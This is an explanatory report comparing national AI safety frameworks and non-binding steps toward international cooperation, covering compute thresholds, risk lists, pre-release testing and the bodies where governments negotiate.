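# National AI safety frameworks as a first step in international cooperation: shared glossaries, common templates and what they can cover

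## What is a national AI safety framework, and what would a non-binding first step be?

A national AI safety framework is a government's written rules or guidance on how people who build and use AI systems should find, reduce and report the systems' risks. China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom each have one in some form, as do the European Union and the state of California. Together, these frameworks cover testing before a model's release, incident reporting, disclosure of safety practices, and uses of AI in which an error could badly hurt someone. Each government wrote for its own legal system, so two frameworks can use the same word for different things or different words for the same thing.

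One proposal is that governments should start by cooperating on terms and report formats, and leave the rules themselves alone for now. This step would be *non-binding*, meaning it would create no legal duty between states.

A few terms recur in nearly every framework. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a test they can apply before anyone knows what a model can do, so they often use a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. *Pre-deployment testing* means testing a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, under some definitions, nearly does. A *high-risk use*, such as hiring or medical care, is a use subject to extra duties because of the harm an error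 could do.

### The forms a framework takes

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report for the Montreal research centre CEIMIA, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) count statutes and executive-branch regulations as hard law, and standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles as soft law. The distinction is not entirely firm, because texts move between the two categories in both directions.

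Statutes are the clearest examples of AI safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and requires extensive documentation and monitoring for high-risk ones. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in 2026. At the city level, a 2021 New York law bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.

An executive order is quicker to issue, but also to revoke. In a 2023 order, President Biden directed the US standards agency, NIST, to write guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told agencies to rescind what they had done under it.

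A technical standard is a document that a standards organisation adopts by a formal consensus procedure. Following it is voluntary at first. But *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a United Nations University report (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026; text dated 15 October 2025), notes that governments may cite a standard in legislation, which makes it a legal requirement.

Government guidelines are even less binding. Singapore relies mainly on voluntary frameworks and adds targeted laws where the risk seems to call for them. The United Kingdom has five general principles, including safety and fairness, which each sector's regulators interpret for themselves. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is also guidance, though China has binding laws on data and cybersecurity as well. A government has *codified* a practice once it has put the practice into any of these kinds of official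 text, whether or not the text is enforceable.

The last form began outside government. In September 2023 some AI companies started to publish their own safety policies. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. These company frameworks describe how a developer plans to test, monitor and control its most capable models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that they deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with cyberattack, and with models that act on their own.

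*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes how two jurisdictions have since made such policies compulsory for some developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, and signatories must supply their framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. Whether a framework goes to a regulator or to the public matters to anyone who hopes to compare frameworks.

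Legal requirements have helped make companies' safety frameworks fuller, though perhaps not stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's report card on AI companies, found that five leading developers had published more complete frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such frameworks remain mostly voluntary elsewhere.

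### Binding on companies, binding between states

A text can bind companies at home without binding states to one another, though people often confuse the two kinds of obligation. SB 53 binds developers but gives California no obligations to other governments. The declarations that governments issued at Bletchley Park in 2023 and at Seoul and Shanghai in 2024 bind neither companies nor states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, states explicitly that they are not international safety regulations.

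By contrast, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first AI treaty to create legal duties for the states that ratify it. It covers AI in the public sector, including companies that act for a public body, but largely lets each state decide how to handle private use, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The treaty could therefore bind a state while changing little for its AI companies.

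Binding texts are also slow to take effect. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, before it enters into force. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). When Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, the EU's ratification was still the only one.

A government can share a strict domestic law with other countries on entirely non-binding terms, which is useful for the proposal about words and formats. For example, if an American and a Chinese official compare their incident forms, the companies that fill in those forms may face fines at home for mistakes, but the comparison creates no obligations between the two states.

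### A ladder of cooperation

The possible steps run roughly as follows, from the least commitment to the most.

1. **Exchanging texts.** Each government gives the others its current rules and guidance, ideally in translation.
2. **Glossary.** In a *shared glossary* the parties accept one definition for each term; in a *parallel glossary* each side gives its own, so that readers can see the differences.
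3. **Crosswalk.** A table matches the provisions of one framework to those of another and exposes the gaps.
4. **Common template.** Different organisations or governments fill in the same fixed questions or fields, so that readers can compare the answers.
5. **Joint testing.** Experts from two or more countries run tests together and compare what they find.
6. **Mutual recognition of results.** One government accepts another's test result instead of repeating the test.
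7. **Treaty.** States take on legal duties to one another.

What a government has to give up differs at each step. One side can draw up a crosswalk alone from published documents. A template requires someone to change what they write down. Joint testing requires access to a model or at least to a method. Mutual recognition requires a government to rely on a foreign judgement about its own citizens' safety, which is a lot to ask of rivals.

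The order is only approximate. Chin and colleagues list mutual recognition agreements as non-binding instruments, alongside declarations and taxonomies, so a step that requires a lot of trust may require little legal commitment. A treaty can also contain less safety policy than a good template, because states can sign one that only sets up an organisation and its funding.

Writers also disagree about how ambitious international cooperation should be. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes mutual recognition of rules, with regular reviews to keep them current. *Physical AI* favours more limited arrangements that would let investigators follow an incident across borders, without assuming that one country will automatically accept another's approval of a product.

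### Three kinds of interoperability

In most of this literature, the term for the goal is *interoperability*, the ability of different systems to work together. For rules, this means that two countries can keep their own frameworks while each can still understand and use what the other produces. Chin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of interoperability.

*Ethical* interoperability is the ability to work together across different moral frameworks. One route to it is shared terminology. NATO members, for example, have committed to six principles for the AI they develop, including lawfulness, reliability and bias mitigation. Another route is disclosure, in which a developer describes how it designed, built and deployed a system, and each institution judges that description by its own principles. A common template takes this second route, so the parties need to agree on what a developer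 should disclose but not on values.

*Legal* interoperability is the coordination of regulatory frameworks through harmonisation, standardisation, reciprocity or cooperation. Chin and colleagues call it a "third way" between fragmentation, where countries have incompatible rules, and harmonisation, where all adopt the same ones. *Technical* interoperability is the compatibility of technical standards, achieved through open standards, common protocols and similar engineering work. Faveri and colleagues use only two categories, regulatory and technical, with none for ethics. The three-way split seems more useful for a glossary because it separates disputes about values from disputes about law or measurement.

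Chin and colleagues also recommend a method for measuring how far ethical commitments agree. Researchers collect each side's published principles, examine how each side interprets the same terms, and then sort the results into a matrix of areas that align, partly align or are incompatible. These stages correspond closely to the bottom three rungs of the ladder. Chin and colleagues' own comparison covers self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data in China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. It is less informative about frontier models and does not include the United States. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the work.

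### Why start low?

The basic argument is that states can compare what they do before they promise anything. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this argument most clearly. Experts had not agreed on what makes a model "frontier" or a system "secure". The G7's code of conduct for AI developers called for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems but gave no technical definition of either word. A government that promises robustness without defining it has promised very little, and its partners cannot tell whether it has kept its word.

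With shared definitions, governments could still demand different amounts of robustness, depending on how much risk they tolerate, but they would measure it on the same scale, as they do for cars and aircraft. Companies would also benefit, since showing that a product is "safe" by ten measures in ten countries is expensive. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) similarly finds that the major regimes share goals but lack a common technical language for risk, and it proposes a layer of machine-readable descriptions beneath national laws.

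There is also a political argument for a modest first step. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), which drew on 714 documents from four international organisations, favours cooperation in specific domains over a search for agreement on broad principles, arguing that practical achievements build progress. Modest steps also survive changes of government better than ambitious ones. If another country had tied its own rules to the Biden order of 2023, those rules would have lost their basis when the order was revoked in January 2025. A table comparing the two countries' rules would only have needed a new column.

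A glossary is not enough on its own. Chin and colleagues warn that ethical interoperability stays difficult even with common terms, because readers in different legal and cultural settings interpret "privacy" or "security" differently. CSIS adds that cooperation takes staff time and that few officials know the subject well. These practical limits may matter as much. Scholars of soft law disagree about whether modest steps lead to firmer ones or replace them.

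### Where governments agree such texts

No single body both includes everyone who matters and does detailed work on frontier models. The closest to a technical working group is a network of *AI safety institutes*, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI and study how to test it. It has ten members, not including China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety institutes" from the name. They completed their first best-practice document in July 2026, about twenty months after their first meeting, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from AISI, the British institute. National interests play a part even in this technical network, and NIST (2026) stated that the American member will use it to "advocate for U.S. interests".

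China has meanwhile built its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai to create it. WAICO's functions include aligning governance rules and technical standards, and it deals only with civilian AI, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Any state may apply to join, and the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement, EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Kenya is the only country in both the institutes' network and the list of 37 members in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

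The United Nations has the widest membership, but its work is the least detailed. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026, and Magliveras sees no prospect of it producing binding rules. The remaining options are the standards organisation ISO, where both American and Chinese bodies take part, and direct talks between the two governments. Experts from both countries also meet in *Track II dialogues*, unofficial talks that supplement or replace official ones.

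| Body | Who belongs | United States | China | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States; the EU also takes part | Yes | No | Voluntary code of conduct for developers |
| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies | Yes | No | AI Principles of 2019, revised in 2024 |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | No | Guidance on testing advanced AI |
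| ISO | National standards bodies, one per country | Yes | Yes | Voluntary technical standards |
| United Nations | 193 member states | Yes | Yes | Resolutions, a scientific panel, the Global Dialogue |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, among them Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa; agreement awaiting ratifications in November 2026 | No | Yes | Capacity building; alignment of rules and standards |
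| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Yes | Yes | Official talks |

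## Which AI systems and which risks do national frameworks cover?

National frameworks differ in which AI systems they cover, which risks they name, and whether anyone has to follow them. Some apply only to the few largest models, while others also cover ordinary software, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

| Text | Legal status | Systems covered | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Main risks |
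|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance, September 2025; version 3.0 followed in September 2026 | AI of all kinds | None in the grading scheme | Flaws in the technology, harmful uses, and effects on society |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding regulation; signing the code is voluntary | AI systems sorted by risk; extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | Health, safety and fundamental rights; for the largest models, weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation |
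| California: SB 53 | State law, in effect since January 2026 | Frontier models; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, loss of control |
| New York: RAISE Act | State law, signed December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Frontier models of large developers | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California |
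| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Binding law, in effect since January 2026 | AI generally; extra duties for "high-impact" uses and very large models | About 10²⁶, with other criteria | Life, physical safety and basic rights |
| United Kingdom: five principles | Guidance that existing regulators apply | Any AI in a regulator's sector | None | No fixed list |

The European row combines two texts, the AI Act and the *Code of Practice* (2025), whose final version dates from 10 July 2025. Most of the AI Act concerns the uses of AI, so a small program can fall under it. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

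Both American rows are state laws, one from California and one from New York. Congress had enacted no binding AI legislation by early 2026, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems. A federal statute could override the state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order does not itself repeal a state law. In July 2026 a Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) commentary, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), still cited both laws as current.

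The British approach needs no definition of a frontier model, but it gives a foreign official very little to put in a table.

### How a compute threshold works

The usual estimate of training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

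Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is four and a half times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. The developer would have systemic-risk duties in the EU, but the model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53. The developer would have to train the same model on about 33 trillion tokens to cross 10²⁶.

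The thresholds also differ in legal effect. In the EU, a model above 10²⁵ is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable. California uses its threshold to define which models its law covers, so the law doesn't apply to models below it.

Governments would need to agree on some terms even to calculate training compute. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If 50 billion of the 500 billion parameters were active at a time, the total would fall to 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds. Governments would also have to agree on whether to count later training, as SB 53 does.

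The problems with measuring compute are small compared with those of defining "dangerous". A compute figure means the same thing in English and Chinese. A developer can estimate it before training begins and check it afterwards from the chips used and the hours they ran. Two governments can compare totals without sharing tests for bioweapons knowledge.

Training compute is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. A specialised biology model can be small and still help someone do serious harm. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it use more compute for each answer. A model also becomes riskier when someone connects it to email, a bank account or laboratory equipment.

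The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed compute threshold. It adds that what counts as frontier AI also depends on a system's tools, permissions and surroundings. This definition is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to use as a legal rule because somebody must test a model to learn whether the rule applies, and governments must first agree on the test.

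According to ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, has proposed an international threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. GCSP's commentary adds that governments should pair the number with evidence of capability and revise it as algorithms improve. That seems sensible, though the top of the range is ten times the bottom. The EU's threshold is below the range, so the EU would have to raise it or keep a separate one for its own law.

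### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's framework has no such number. TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency centre, released version 2.0 in September 2025. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that contributors included leading research labs and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei, so the framework is a reasonable guide to what Chinese specialists think.

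The drafters sorted nearly thirty risks into three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from the technology itself. A model may invent facts, for example, or reproduce bias in its training data.
- **Application risks** come from use. They include deepfakes and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and heavy demand for electricity.

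Accounts disagree on whether the third class was new in version 2.0. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as an addition. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to version 1.0, from 2024. Version 2.0 probably introduced the heading but kept some of its contents from version 1.0, since Sheehan and Singer quote a sentence about employment from the earlier version.

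The core of the document pairs each risk with a technical countermeasure. It recommends keeping sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training to prevent weapons misuse. To guard against loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and calls for people to make the final decision at critical stages. Other entries offer little detail. Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but its countermeasure is little more than a call for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

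Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks. An assessor considers how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, then assigns one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. Regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt the scheme, so a health regulator and a transport regulator could grade similar systems differently. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard.

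GCSP's commentary claims that TC260's framework has a special tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ FLOP. This is doubtful, at least for version 2.0, because neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer mention a compute figure in their accounts of the grading, and the scale of a system's use is different from the computation used to train it.

The framework may have more influence than its non-binding status suggests. TC260 published a draft plan for supporting standards four months after version 1.0, and some of the resulting standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. In a state television interview (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared version 3.0, which is not mandatory law, to a ruler that regulators can hold up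 against a company.

That version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September. It keeps the three classes and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that models are beginning to improve themselves, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. Three Chinese ministries had already issued a joint policy on agents in May, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

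Sheehan and Singer think the main audience for version 2.0 was Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, although the drafters publish each version in both Chinese and English. They see it as an example for other countries to consider, but not as groundwork for any specific international agreement. The domestic focus could be an advantage for a parallel glossary, since the text probably shows how Chinese officials use these terms at home.

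### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

The most detailed comparison of the two countries predates Framework 2.0 and both state laws. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. They labelled 430 passages by risk and type of policy. They then rated the overlap on each topic as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed with important differences, and weak if most of it reflected different understandings.

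| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; decisions that people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

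The strongest agreement on risk concerned ordinary product quality. Disclosure, the policy that a common template depends on most, was among the weakest.

Among dangerous capabilities, Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" between the United States and China on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the two countries framed the problem differently. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, in the same group as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order focused on how much AI adds to what a would-be attacker could already do with the internet. The Chinese approach checks whether a model produces a banned answer, while the American one checks whether the answer makes a weapon easier to build. A model could pass one test and fail the other, so "biological risk" is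 a good candidate for a parallel glossary.

Documents from both countries mentioned harmful code or autonomous cyberattacks. American officials also worried that their rivals would gain these abilities, a concern they cannot easily share with China. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese interest in models that copy themselves or escape human control, but much more in the United States. They found little Chinese discussion of persuasion as a dangerous capability, although Chinese rules have long targeted algorithms that can mobilise the public.

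The ratings are judgements by two authors, who rated each topic independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not formally measure how consistently its members labelled passages. The study is also dated, because the team collected the documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which has since been revoked. The team also left out state law. A repeat of the study now would need to replace most of the American material and focus largely on SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

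### Content, rights and labour

National frameworks differ most on political content. *Bounding the Black Box* places three sets of binding measures at the core of Chinese AI regulation, covering recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023) and generative AI services (2023). The generative AI measures require security assessments and adherence to "core socialist values" from services that can influence public opinion. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy mainly through non-binding documents.

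A Chinese developer has legal duties about what its chatbot writes, but mostly just guidance about weapons. In California, SB 53 gives large developers duties about catastrophic risk but none about political content. Both governments could therefore use the same form titled "AI safety" and expect answers about different risks.

The frameworks also differ in how much weight they give to individual rights. EU law gives great weight to harm to these rights, whereas *Bounding the Black Box* argues that the Chinese measures classify systems mainly by their capacity to shape political discussion. Privacy was the only risk for which Siddiqui and colleagues rated the overlap as weak. American policy is harder to classify because the states and the federal government have different priorities.

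Chinese risk lists include labour more often than Western laws on frontier models do. Framework 2.0 warns of a significant decline in demand for traditional labour, and the World Internet Conference report lists employment among its longer-term risks. SB 53 does not treat job losses as a catastrophic risk. The AI Act covers hiring software because a bad decision could wrong an applicant, but it does not address how many jobs will remain.

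### Are the powers converging?

The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), launched in July, makes the strongest claim of convergence. It covers the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), a press note for the launch, these governments are increasingly adopting complementary approaches to four extreme risks: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control. The Strategic Foresight Group wants a global compact with minimum safeguards and argues that countries that import AI can set safety conditions even if they build no frontier models.

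The lists match quite well. The EU's code identifies essentially the same four risks. SB 53 covers all of them except manipulation, and Framework 2.0 covers weapons and loss of control along with deepfakes and other harmful content. Governments with little contact over AI policy have arrived at similar concerns, perhaps because their experts read many of the same papers.

But some of the evidence for convergence among states is weak because it comes from developers' policies and draft bills, which can show a shared concern but not that a legislature has acted on it. GCSP's commentary promoting *The Essential Convergence* counts frameworks from the Shanghai AI Lab and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, alongside national laws and a discussion draft in the US Congress. It also describes Brazil as having passed a law, while the report's executive summary describes Brazil as still developing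 one.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a stricter method. It counts only texts whose provisions act on a risk specific to general-purpose AI. Mentioning new AI models as background is not enough. Loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction automatically meet this part of the test.

By that standard, SB 53 and the EU's code would count for both dangers. Framework 2.0 might also count, since its countermeasures address them directly, but it creates no duty to act. The US federal executive order of June 2026 is voluntary for developers and, according to GCSP, centred on cybersecurity. The powers are closer to agreeing on which risks are worrying than on what rules to impose.

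Practice is further behind. The World Internet Conference group examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical testing and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The group warns against reading its results as a ranking. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, described a similar weakness in China, which still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data and for back doors in open-source components.

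The range of risks covered has expanded, especially in China. In 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a draft standard, then removed the reference from a later draft, as Siddiqui and colleagues noted. A year later it included weapons misuse and loss of human control in Framework 2.0, and in 2026 it added a warning about models that improve themselves.

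American federal policy has become narrower over the same period. According to GCSP, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The protocol would cover part of the misuse problem, but not a model that escapes its developer's control.

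## What do frameworks require before a model is released, and can test results be compared across borders?

Governments that worry about similar risks still want different tests before a model is released. They also disagree about who should run the tests and who should see the results.

| Framework | Who tests | For what | When | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | The government, which shares assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
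| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI, if the developer agrees | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Before release | The government and the developer; AISI publishes some findings |
| EU: Code of Practice | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The code's four systemic risks | Before the model goes on the EU market | The EU's AI Office |
| California: SB 53 | The developer | Catastrophic risk | By the time of release | The public, in summary |
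| China: basic safety requirements for generative AI | The service provider or an outside evaluator | 31 risks, mostly in what the model writes | Before the service opens to the public, and again after major updates | Regulators, through filing and registration |

### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for developers.

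The testing process is classified and measures how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". State laws use compute thresholds instead.

The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The government can have the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to those partners, so the public may wait longer. A developer that offered only two days would still comply with the order. The order sets no pass mark and has no rule for a model that does badly. It also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

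The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member of the institutes' network, runs separate voluntary tests. According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI access to models before release since 2024, and other leading labs have joined them. Outsiders may now learn less from these tests. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays a report that the administration told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing its findings on leading models.

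### Has voluntary review become licensing?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes from these events that the programme is voluntary "in name only".

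Some writers on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order establishes involuntary preapproval, as its author had argued from the start. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It adds that officials justified the export controls with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation.

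The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* puts more weight on the order's disclaimer, which ruled out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It concedes that a compulsory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities.

The order created no licence, and the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic. But a developer that has just watched a rival lose its product has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. OpenAI plausibly did so, though the evidence is two episodes a fortnight apart. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented its limited release as the best route to wider access, but objected to such a process as a long-term default. Developers may have less protection under this arrangement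 than under a licence, because a licensing law would normally publish its criteria and allow appeals.

### A framework that other governments cannot read

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House has not published the framework itself, although it is not classified.

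The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it received 132 pages, with almost everything of substance redacted, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. By early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

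Leaks provide a few more details. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would store models in high-security environments, keep detailed logs of who opens them, and involve officials from several offices in each review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that companies submit closed models, and that the framework doesn't restrict open models after release. Many leading Chinese models are open, so the framework would do little to restrict them.

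A foreign official entering the American framework in a common template could fill in the subject, the maximum period and the agencies involved, but would have to leave the test and the threshold blank.

It is also unclear whether an American developer may show an unreleased model to a foreign government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists this among the matters that the unpublished framework leaves unsettled. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.)

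*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits pre-release tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. It also depends on the goodwill of the US government. The non-binding arrangement between the two allies broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration dropped the request within about three weeks, by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

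### Europe and California leave testing to developers

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer itself evaluates its model for the four systemic risks and reports to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. Independent evaluators normally take part as well, unless, for example, the model is similar to one that the developer has already shown to be safe.

The code also requires evaluations to have *internal validity*, meaning that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, and *external validity*, meaning that the result holds outside test conditions. Evaluations must also be reproducible, so that someone else could repeat them and get a similar result. Of these requirements, reproducibility would help a foreign institute most, because the institute could rerun a test without first having to trust the developer.

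California's requirements are lighter. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its own risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved in them, but it does not prescribe particular tests.

### China's tests began with content

China's published tests are far more specific. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, covers generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It is a recommended standard (GB/T 45654), but regulators use it to support the compulsory filing and registration of these services. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard.

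An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five concern commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information. The list has no separate entries for weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control.

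To test for these risks, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions in every language and medium that its service supports. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so the provider has some choice about which risks the remaining questions cover. It must update the bank every month. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

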